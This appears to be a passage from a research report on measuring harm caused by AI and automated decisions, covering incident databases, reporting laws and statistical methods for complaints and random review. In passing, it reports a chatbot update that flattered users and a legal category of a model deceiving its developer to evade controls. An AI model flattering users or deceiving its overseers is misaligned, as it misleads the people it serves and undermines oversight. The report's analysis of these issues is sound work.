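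However, the conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The researchers estimated exposure by multiplying the number of chatbot users by OpenAI's figure of 0.15% a week, then estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests. The ratio of harm to exposure is therefore the same as that share. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary use. The fall between the two years is more believable, provided that better answers to hard test questions also meant better answers to real users, and that other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's did.

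### Whether trends are safer than levels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when two periods are compared. If a database records 1% of harms in both years, it misses 99% of them, but a doubling of harm still shows up as a doubling of entries. In general:

change in recorded harms = change in exposure × change in harm rate × change in recording rate

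Here each change is the second year's value divided by the first year's. The argument works if the last factor is close to 1, which is doubtful for AI in recent years. Corporate disclosure shows how quickly reporting can change. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, named AI as a material risk in 2023, and 72% in 2025. AI use grew quickly in that time, but some of the sixfold increase must reflect a new willingness to mention the subject. If journalists and database contributors changed their habits half as much, they could triple the number of entries without any change in harm.

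The share of incidents that get recorded can also fall. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that public attention brings in more reports, but each failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. They suspect that growing under-reporting is the much stronger effect in the AI Incident Database.

That suspicion makes Trout and colleagues' own trend harder to interpret. They built an index of incidents from the database's entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and company data such as banned accounts. Between 2023 and 2025 the index rose to 3.8 times its original level, while an index of AI use rose to 19 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, which they read as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated by leaving out one or two data series.

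This check shows that the result does not depend on any one source, but it cannot show that recording rates stayed the same. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period. If AI had caused as much harm per use in 2025 as in 2023, harm would have risen 19-fold, and the database's recording rate would have fallen by almost 90%. Such a fall is plausible, because a database that depends on a small group of contributors and editors cannot easily process 19 times as many incidents after two years. The figures are consistent with a large improvement in safety, a database that could not keep up, or some of each.

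A trend in recorded incidents is more convincing when it runs against the likely reporting bias. If press interest in a type of accident grew while recorded accidents fell, the accidents themselves probably became rarer. When press interest and recorded accidents both rise, the records are much weaker evidence that accidents became more common. Jiao and colleagues found that recorded incidents involving children rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated after 2022, but use of AI and public concern about it grew over the same years.

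### Reports that the law requires

Making companies report incidents would reduce the dependence on news coverage. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require this for some AI systems, but each law covers only a small part of the harm described so far.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. A separate article requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

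The EU AI Act does not require providers to report near misses. Discrimination by a hiring tool could be reportable as a breach of fundamental rights, but the provider would usually have to compare many applicants' results to discover it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has to combine the reports that reach different authorities or share them with the public. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules also leaves it unclear whether providers have to report anything before December 2027.

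California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include:

- death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour
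- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The law requires deception of this kind to be reported even if it has harmed nobody. This is a strength, because an event without a victim would never produce a complaint. But the law does not help people when an ordinary system wrongly refuses them a job or a loan.

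New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Neither state requires public disclosure of the incidents.

All of these laws depend on companies noticing what went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though engineers were already watching these technical services for faults. Companies will find it even harder to detect bad advice that a user believes, so they may comply fully with a reporting law and never report such advice.

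### Medical devices

The United States has an older and broader system for medical devices, some of which use AI. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to contribute to one if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. Unlike the AI laws in Europe, California and New York, the system makes most reports public and includes some near misses.

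The FDA's database of medical device reports is a poor guide to how often medical AI causes harm. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, because many events go unreported and the reports do not show how often people use each device. The reporting rules also fit a broken pump better than a mistaken prediction. Software that helps to read scans will miss some tumours even when it works as designed, so a single missed tumour may not look like a malfunction. If the radiologist also misses it, the patient may find out a year later and never learn that software was involved. A single report also would not show that the software misses more tumours in one group of patients than in another.

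The system also leaves out AI not sold as a medical device, including the software insurers use to review claims and most general-purpose chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues report that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Yet in a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, about twice the share in 2024.

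## Estimating hidden harm from complaint data

The FDA's warning against calculating rates from its device reports applies to any collection of complaints. Some statisticians work around this problem by asking a question that needs less information, such as whether one group suffers more than another, while others try to estimate the filing rate itself. Several of these methods work well under the right conditions, but all of them depend on information or assumptions from outside the complaints.

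### A group's share of the complaints

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test for whether a system harms some groups more than others. The test needs complaints about one system, such as a bank's lending software, so the AI incident databases are unsuitable. The overseer must also know the make-up of the population the system dealt with. She divides each group's share of the complaints by its share of that population. If women over 65 are 5% of a bank's applicants but 10% of the people who complain, their ratio is 2. She picks a threshold, β, and flags any group whose ratio exceeds it.

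Complaints arrive one at a time, and an overseer who repeated an ordinary significance test after each one would get too many false alarms. Dai and colleagues instead use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group, no matter how often the overseer checks.

One version works like a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets that the next complaint will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if its ratio were exactly β. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with β set at 2, one possible bet multiplies her money by 1.8 if the complaint comes from the group and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the group sends 20% of complaints, she breaks even on average (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1). If it sends 40%, her money tends to grow. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, she flags a group when its $1 reaches $290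 (29 ÷ 0.1), which would typically take about 56 complaints for a group that sends 40% of them.

A flag shows only that a group sends more than its share of complaints. Whether it also suffers more than its share of harm depends on over-reporting, meaning the group's complaints per harmed person divided by the same figure for the whole population:

share of complaints ÷ share of population = relative risk × over-reporting

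Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the overall harm rate. If the overseer knows over-reporting is at most *b*, a ratio above β means the relative risk is at least β/*b*. For example, if the ratio is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The formula allows for complaints from unharmed people, but these can make *b* larger.

### Vaccines and mortgages

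Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). They sorted people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With β at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it still flagged the men by 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

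Conditions here were unusually good because people with myocarditis usually see a doctor. VAERS also combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from health professionals and manufacturers, so less depends on whether the patient decides to report. The researchers also knew which side effect to look for, although they note that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted the same search at the time.

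Their second example used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US mortgage lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in the national data. The researchers counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income, and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They had no real complaints, so they simulated three patterns of complaints. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 runs. "True risk" is the actual relative risk of the first group it flagged.

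| Refused applicants who complain | Largest over-reporting in any group | Complaints needed at β = 1.2 | True risk | Complaints needed at β = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All of them | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups did face a higher risk, even when most complaints came from people who did not count as harmed. The formula did not guarantee this. With β at 1.8 and over-reporting of up to 2.3, it guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.78, so a flagged group could still have a below-average risk. A faster version of the test did worse in one setting, where the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

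The simulation also left out differences between groups in how often harmed people complain, the problem most likely to mislead the test. In all three patterns, an applicant's chance of complaining depended only on her finances, so harmed applicants had the same filing rate whatever their race, sex or age. The over-reporting came entirely from refused applicants who did not count as harmed. Raval's fraud cases suggest that filing rates among real victims differ a good deal between communities.

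### When the group that complains less suffers more

The hypothetical agency from the first section has this problem. Group A is half of the population and sends 79% of the complaints, so its ratio is 1.58. Group B's ratio is 0.42. A test with a threshold of 1.5 will flag group A once enough complaints have arrived. With the same 10% limit on false alarms and the best possible bets, that would typically take about 700 complaints, nearly twice as many as the agency received. With a threshold of 1.2, it would take only about 40.

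Group A's true relative risk is 0.67, because its harm rate is 4% and the average is 6%. More complaints would make the overseer more certain that A is over-represented and more likely to draw the wrong conclusion about harm. The test would never flag group B, whose relative risk is 1.33.

To avoid this mistake, the overseer needs a *b* of at least 2.37, which is A's filing rate of 15% divided by the overall rate of 6.3%. A ratio of 1.58 then implies a relative risk of at least 0.67, which is correct and gives no reason to think that A is worse off. If she assumed a *b* of 1.25, she would wrongly conclude from A's flag that the group suffers at least 1.2 times the average harm. She cannot determine which value to use from the complaints, because calculating the overall filing rate requires knowing how many people were harmed, which is what she is trying to find out.

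The agency example assumes a large gap, with group A's filing rate 7.5 times group B's. Raval's main estimate implies a roughly 2.6-fold gap between areas with no Black residents and areas where everyone is Black, though the most extreme of his nine cases implies about eightfold. Even a 2.6-fold gap would hide the harm. Group B would send 231 complaints instead of 80, group A's ratio would fall to 1.13, and a threshold of 1.2 would flag neither group, even though B still suffers twice as much harm as A.

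A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a group's decisions, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the group is safe, especially if the group is small. If two groups have the same ratio, the test tends to flag the larger one first, and in the mortgage example Dai and colleagues left out groups with less than 0.1% of applicants.

### Weighting complaints

An overseer who knew the filing rates could correct the complaint counts directly. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) explain in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* that these rates are difficult to estimate because, without further assumptions, an event that nobody reported looks the same in the data as one that never happened. Every method of estimating filing rates therefore has to add an assumption or outside data.

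The simplest correction is to divide each group's complaints by its filing rate:

people harmed = complaints ÷ filing rate

At the agency, this correctly gives 300 ÷ 0.15 = 2,000 harmed people in group A and 80 ÷ 0.02 = 4,000 in group B. Each complaint represents about seven harmed people in group A and 50 in group B.

Raval used his nine fraud cases to calculate such weights for every US zip code, based on characteristics such as race, income and age. He set the weight of the median zip code at 1. Half of all zip codes have weights between 0.86 and 1.19, so the correction makes little difference in most places. But the median weight for majority-Black zip codes is 1.97, so a complaint from a typical one counts about twice as much as one from the median zip code.

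He then applied the weights to all the 2015 fraud complaints in the FTC's database. Before weighting, areas where nearly everyone was Black had 30% to 40% more complaints per resident than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their estimated rate of victimisation was about 3.5 times as high. Areas where nearly everyone was Hispanic had about half as many complaints per resident as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their estimated rate of victimisation was 10% higher. Raval notes that fraud surveys have also found much higher victimisation among minorities, which is some support for the weights.

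But the weights come from nine cases, and Raval applied them to every kind of fraud. If filing rates follow a different pattern for fake charities than for payday loans, the corrected figures will be wrong. Small errors in the estimated filing rate matter most where few people file. If the agency's overseer mistook group B's 2% filing rate for 4%, she would estimate 2,000 harmed people in each group and see no disparity.

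Such weights are also harder to obtain for automated decisions. Raval could treat everyone on a fraudulent company's customer list as a victim. A lender has a list of everyone its software refused, but most of the refusals may be correct, and the list does not show which were wrong.

### Repeated reports of the same problem

Complaint data can sometimes be used to estimate the filing rate. If a tree falls across a pavement, several people may report it. The first report establishes that there is a problem, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people in that area report problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea to develop a method that needs no separate count of fallen trees. They also proved that without duplicate reports, complaint data cannot separate how often problems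 occur from how often people report them.

They assume that, once a problem exists, people report it independently and at a steady average rate, λ. The estimate is

λ = reports after the first ÷ days observed after the first

with both numbers added up over all problems of the same type. The count stops when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed period. Suppose the city observes three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report, and receives one, two and three more reports about them. Then λ is 6 ÷ 60, or 0.1 a day, and the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ λ, or ten days. The same model gives the share of problems that nobody reports. If a problem lasts *T* days, that share is e^(−λ*T*), so 37% of problems lasting ten days would leave no trace in the data.

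Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York City's parks department between 2017 and 2020. The table shows the estimated average wait before someone reports a problem with an average-sized tree.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
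| Damage involving roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People in Queens took about twice as long to report a similar problem. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. Reporting rates were higher in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in those with more college graduates. The researchers also found large differences between neighbourhoods in more than 900,000 reports from Chicago, but the links with some demographic factors were different.

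These estimates are fairly convincing because more dangerous problems drew faster reports, as one would expect, and because the researchers checked the method against storms whose timing they knew. They are also useful to the parks department, which was considering whether to prioritize problems that had probably gone unreported longest and to send inspectors to areas that report slowly. One weakness is that, under the fitted model, about two-thirds of problems would draw no second report during the observation period. If some of these are hard to see, similar problems may never draw a first report either, and the estimated waits would be too short.

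The method fails when each harm has only one possible reporter. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, because the people who could report them are likely to talk to each other. A wrongly refused loan is even more private. A second complaint from the same applicant shows her persistence but does not help estimate how many other people stayed silent.

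Estimating hidden harm from repeated reports could work for faults that many users of an AI system encounter separately. If a city's chatbot gives everyone the same wrong deadline for a benefit, repeated reports would show how readily users report wrong answers. Someone would have to recognise that the reports concern the same fault, and the estimate would cover only errors that users can notice.

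### Comparing similar cases

An overseer can still learn something from complaints about private harms if it knows what kinds of case they come from. Complainants are known victims, while everyone else is "unlabelled", meaning they may or may not have suffered harm. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a version that compares groups. It can estimate, under certain assumptions, how common a harm is in one group relative to another, but it cannot estimate how many people in each group suffer it.

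Suppose the agency sorts its files into simple and complicated ones. The software harms 2% of people with simple files and 12% of people with complicated ones, regardless of group. A larger share of Group B's files are complicated, so its overall harm rate is higher. The overseer does not know the harm rates, but she can see the figures in this table.

| Type of file | Group A: files | Group A: complaints per 1,000 | Group B: files | Group B: complaints per 1,000 |
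|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40,000 | 3 | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| Complicated | 10,000 | 18 | 30,000 | 2.4 |

In both groups, complicated files draw six times as many complaints as simple ones, so she gives simple files a risk of 1 and complicated files a risk of 6. The average is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 in group A and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 in group B. She correctly concludes that group B suffers twice as much harm, without knowing either filing rate. The real method does the same with many characteristics at once, by fitting the model

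chance of a complaint = risk given the characteristics of the case × the group's filing rate

Doubling every risk and halving every filing rate would fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine the scale of either. The unknown scale cancels out when she divides one group's average risk by the other's.

Shanmugam and Pierson applied the method to intimate partner violence, which doctors diagnose in only about a quarter of cases. They used the hospital records of women admitted through an emergency department, treating a diagnosis as a known case and injuries and other conditions as the characteristics. They estimated that partner violence was about twice as common among unmarried patients as among other patients, consistent with earlier research. A later version of the paper is Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson's *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*. In tests on records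 with simulated illnesses, where the right answer was known, the method was more consistently accurate than the other methods tested, some of which gave estimates more than four times the true ratio.

The method assumes that every recorded case is genuine, so an overseer should use only complaints that a reviewer has upheld. It also assumes that all harmed people within a group are equally likely to complain. If people with complicated files lose more money and therefore complain twice as often, the estimated ratio at the agency would be about 2.4 instead of 2.

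The most serious assumption for AI oversight is that people with the same characteristics face the same risk whichever group they belong to, which rules out direct discrimination. If the two groups had the same mix of files but the software harmed group B twice as often on every type, complicated files would still draw six times as many complaints in both groups. The method would so find no difference in harm and would attribute the whole gap in complaints to group B's filing rate. Shanmugam and Pierson recommend two checks on whether the model fits the data, but this example would pass both.

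They do show that the direction of the error is often known. If the group that suffers more overall also faces a higher risk in otherwise identical cases, the method underestimates the gap. Any disparity it finds is then probably real, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of people:

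total = people on list 1 × people on list 2 ÷ people on both

Suppose an advice centre has helped 200 people harmed by the agency's software, and 40 of them are among the 380 who complained to the agency. The estimate is 380 × 200 ÷ 40 = 1,900 harmed people, but the true number is 6,000.

The formula requires that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. That is reasonable for well-mixed fish but not for complainants, because people who have the time, confidence and knowledge to visit an advice centre are also more likely to complain to the agency. Here 20% of the centre's clients complained, compared with 6.3% of all harmed people. If the lists were unrelated, only about 13 people would be on both.

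Splitting the lists by group helps only a little. Even if all 200 of the centre's clients came from group A, its 15% filing rate would put only 30 of them on both lists, so differences between the groups cannot fully explain the overlap of 40. Suppose that 170 clients came from group A, with 38 on both lists, and 30 came from group B, with two on both. The estimates would be about 1,340 for group A and 1,200 for group B, which together are still less than half of the true total. The estimate for group B would also depend on just two people. One more person on both lists would lower it to 800, and one fewer would raise it to 2,400.

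Lists can also overlap too little. If the advice centre solves most problems itself, few of its clients will need to complain to the agency, and the estimate will be too high. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of these connections, but they must still make assumptions about people who are on no list. The agency's figures would be the same whether it had harmed 1,900 people or had harmed 6,000, of whom 4,100 would never approach anyone. This problem disappears if one list comes from a random sample of decisions, because chance then determines who is on it.

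### Groups that almost never file

All these methods work poorly as the filing rate approaches zero. Suppose group B's filing rate were 0.02% instead of 2%. Its 4,000 harmed people would send an average of 0.8 complaints, with a 45% chance of sending none. If none arrived, weighting could not help, because zero times any weight is still zero, and there would be no repeated reports to count or names to match between lists.

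Even if the overseer knew the filing rate, she could learn very little from the lack of complaints. If the harm rate were 30%, the 50,000 decisions about group B would produce three complaints on average, with a 5% chance of none. She could therefore rule out harm rates above about 30%, but not the true rate of 8%.

Comparing similar cases would still give an estimate, based on group A's complaints and the mix of files in group B. The estimate would be right if the software treats the same file the same way in both groups, but the overseer would have no complaints from group B to check this against. She would be most likely to miss harms that affect only group B, such as a translation error in letters to people who do not speak English.

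An overseer can report a range instead of a single estimate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest this for research using incident databases, and note that the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. With group B's original 80 complaints, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.16% to 100%, but good evidence that at least 1% of harmed people file would lower the upper limit to 16%. That evidence has to come from outside the complaints, such as from a survey or a review of randomly chosen decisions.

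### Public reporting for individual systems

Complaints would be more useful if more people filed them and someone looked for patterns. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose public reporting schemes that each cover a single AI system, such as ChatGPT or one bank's lending software. Anyone affected could describe what happened. The organisation running the scheme would decide in advance which patterns should lead to action, then analyse the reports together as they arrived. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no such public scheme for AI in mainstream use.

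They argue that users can discover problems nobody thought to test for, and give the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example. Users posted its flattery online, and the posts spread widely because many were funny or shocking. OpenAI responded less decisively to reports of people developing spiritual delusions after long conversations. The researchers suggest that this was partly because most of these reports appeared on Reddit as individual stories, although they accept that the problem was also harder to fix. A permanent reporting system would not depend on which failures make popular posts.

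Dai and colleagues also point to campaigns that gathered evidence in this way. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Another project, FairFare, collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and its results led to legislation.

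A company that runs the scheme can investigate reports about its own system and fix what it finds, but it can also keep the results to itself. A charity or regulator is freer to publish them but has less information about the system, and charities often run out of money. A hospital or other customer falls in between, since it can press the supplier for changes and stop using the product.

A public scheme could help some people who do not currently complain. Someone who blamed herself for a refusal might reconsider if she saw that many similar applicants had also reported being refused. The researchers acknowledge, however, that reports may be biased or dishonest, and that people may not know the scheme exists or may find reporting too much trouble.

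More complaints would not necessarily give a more accurate picture of who suffers harm. Suppose a new scheme raised group A's filing rate from 15% to 30%, but group B's only from 2% to 3%. Complaints would rise from 380 to 720, giving reviewers many more faults to fix, but group A's share of complaints would grow from 79% to 83%.

Whoever runs such a scheme also needs to know the make-up of the population the system affects. Outsiders can find this out for mortgages because the US government publishes data on applicants. Employers rarely publish comparable data about their applicants. A charity that collected complaints about a hiring tool might learn that 30% came from applicants over 50, but it could not tell whether that was more or less than their share of all applicants.

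## Random review of decisions: designs, sample sizes and precedents

Unlike an outside charity, the organisation that runs an automated system has a list of the people it made decisions about. A random review samples files from that list. People who never complain are as likely to be sampled as people who do, so the overseer can estimate the harm rate without knowing how often people complain.

### Drawing and judging the sample

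The overseer first lists every decision from a given period, approvals as well as refusals. She sorts the files into the groups she wants to compare and uses a random-number generator to draw a fixed number from each. Reviewers then decide each case afresh from the evidence and record an error if they find that the system got it wrong. Even a complete list of decisions leaves out people who never got as far as one, such as those who never saw an advertisement.

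The reviewers should not know who complained, because they might search those files harder for mistakes. They also should not see the software's answer before reaching their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form biased people's labels towards an AI grader's verdict by displaying it.

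The overseer then calculates each group's error rate, corrects the errors and looks for other decisions with the same fault. The hypothetical agency from the first section made 50,000 decisions about each group and harmed 4% of group A and 8% of group B. If reviewers read 1,000 random files from each group, they will find about 40 errors in A and 80 in B. The usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

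where *p* is the share of sampled files with an error and *n* is the number of files. It runs from 2.8% to 5.2% for group A and from 6.3% to 9.7% for group B. The agency's 380 complaints had made group A look worse off, but these intervals do not even overlap, and group B's is the higher one. Scaled up to all 50,000 decisions, they imply between 1,400 and 2,600 harmed people in group A and between 3,200 and 4,800 in group B.

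### How many files to read

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. A sample of 1,000 gives almost as precise an estimate for five million decisions as for 50,000, so reviewers of a large system need to check only a small share of its decisions. Random review is much harder for a landlord who screens 300 applicants a year, who would have to check nearly all of them or pool results with other landlords using the same software.

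Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many files. If the aim is to compare two groups, the number depends mainly on the gap between them. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] ÷ (*p*A − *p*B)²

| Error rates in the two groups | Files needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
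| 4% and 6% | 1,860 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,740 |

The overseer therefore has to decide how large a gap would lead her to act. If she would do nothing about a difference of one percentage point, she has no reason to pay for 13,000 reviews to detect it.

Small groups need to be sampled separately. If a group makes up 1% of a lender's applicants, a simple random sample of 2,000 files will include only about 20 from that group. If the group's true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* files without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n* (the "rule of three"). Even if all 20 files are clean, the error rate could therefore be as high as about 15%, whereas 300 clean files would lower that limit to about 1%. The usual solution is to draw 300 files from the small group, then give each one less weight when calculating the rate for all applicants.

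Rare harms are hard to measure by random review in groups of any size, because the samples must be large. Anthropic's classifier flagged severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 3,900 randomly chosen conversations and find no cases. To estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value, at the same confidence, they would have to read about 80,000.

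### Adding the complaints

In two-phase sampling, reviewers examine every complaint and a random sample of the cases without one. The estimate is

people harmed = confirmed complaints + cases without a complaint × error rate in the sample

At the agency, reviewers confirm 300 complaints from group A, leaving 49,700 cases without a confirmed complaint. They find about 34 errors in a random sample of 1,000 of these, so they estimate that errors affected 300 + 49,700 × 0.034 ≈ 1,990 people. For group B, they confirm 80 complaints and find about 79 errors in a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining 49,920 cases, which gives an estimate of 80 + 49,920 × 0.079 ≈ 4,020 people. The true numbers are 2,000 for group A and 4,000 for group B.

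The multiplication is essential. An analyst who pooled the reviewed files without it would count 334 errors in 1,300 files for group A (26%) and 159 in 1,080 for group B (15%). Group A would again look worse off, because complaints make up a larger share of its reviewed files.

Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. Doctors often do a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients whose first test was positive. A study of those patients misses most of the people the first test wrongly cleared, so the first test looks better at detecting disease than it is. In 1983 the statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a method to correct for this bias. For each result of the first test, it takes the disease rate among patients who had the definitive test and applies it to everyone with that result.

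Two-phase sampling makes the same correction, with complaints in place of positive tests. If the agency opened only the files people complained about, complaints would seem to catch every error, because every error it knew of would have come with a complaint. The random sample shows that complaints catch about 6% of errors. Begg and Greenes had to assume that the verified patients were typical of others with the same test result, but an overseer who samples the unreported cases at random does not need that assumption.

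### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors and mark some correct decisions as wrong, which the discussion so far has not taken into account. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of errors she catches, and her specificity is the share of correct decisions she accepts.

Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%. Among 1,000 files from group A, the reviewer catches 32 of the 40 errors but also wrongly flags 48 of the 960 correct decisions. She reports 80 errors, or 8%, when the true rate is 4%. For group B she reports 110, or 11%, when the true rate is 8%. Both figures are too high, and the gap between the groups shrinks from four percentage points to three. False alarms cause most of the distortion because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones.

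The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the observed rate as true errors caught plus false alarms and solving for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4% for group A and 0.06 ÷ 0.75 = 8% for group B.

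The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.75 also magnifies the sampling error. Group A's interval widens from 2.8–5.2% to about 1.8–6.2%, even if the overseer knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity exactly. She usually has to estimate them by having a senior panel decide some of the files again, and small errors in these estimates can change the corrected rate substantially. If specificity were 92% instead of 95%, false alarms alone could account for the whole observed 8%, and the corrected rate would be zero.

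In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate rested on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labelled examples to evaluate a classifier that judges whether two peer-review comments are similar. The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). Even so, any observed rate below 3.2% had to count as zero.

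That correction also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case, which is risky when comparing groups. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 4%, but reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct decisions in group A and 9% in group B, perhaps because more of group B's documents are translations. Reviewers will report errors in about 12% of group B's files, and a correction based on group A's figures will reduce this only to 9%. The overseer would find a large disparity that doesn't exist, so she should measure reviewers' accuracy separately in each group.

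Human experts are also an imperfect standard, because they sometimes disagree. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review which found that people checking hospital records for harm agreed 83–94% of the time. Their agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is one reason to use a panel for hard cases, as the federal inspectors did with Medicare Advantage denials.

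Some errors also can't be detected from the file alone, like the merged credit records in the first section's example. Asking a few of the people in the sample whether their file is accurate would give some idea of how common such errors are.

### AI graders checked against people

An AI grader could read all 100,000 of the agency's files, but the agency would still have to measure the grader's accuracy against human judgement. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions with customers, an AI grader reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct such a result, because it always turns an observed rate of zero into a corrected rate of zero or less.

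Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine the two. People label a random subsample, the AI grades everything, and the overseer uses the AI's grades to adjust for luck in the draw. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a refined version, which in words is

estimate = human rate in subsample + λ × (AI rate in all files − AI rate in subsample)

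Suppose the AI flags 8.0% of all files in group A. In the 1,000 that people also labelled, it flags 8.3%, and people find errors in 4.2%. The subsample seems to contain slightly more bad files than average, so the estimate should be slightly below 4.2%. The weight on this correction, λ, depends on how closely the AI's grades track the human ones. With a λ of 0.4, the estimate is 4.2% + 0.4 × (8.0% − 8.3%) ≈ 4.1%.

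A mediocre grader saves much less human work than you might expect from its speed. When the true error rate is 4%, a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes 1,000 human reviews about as informative as 1,400. One with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity makes them about as informative as 3,300.

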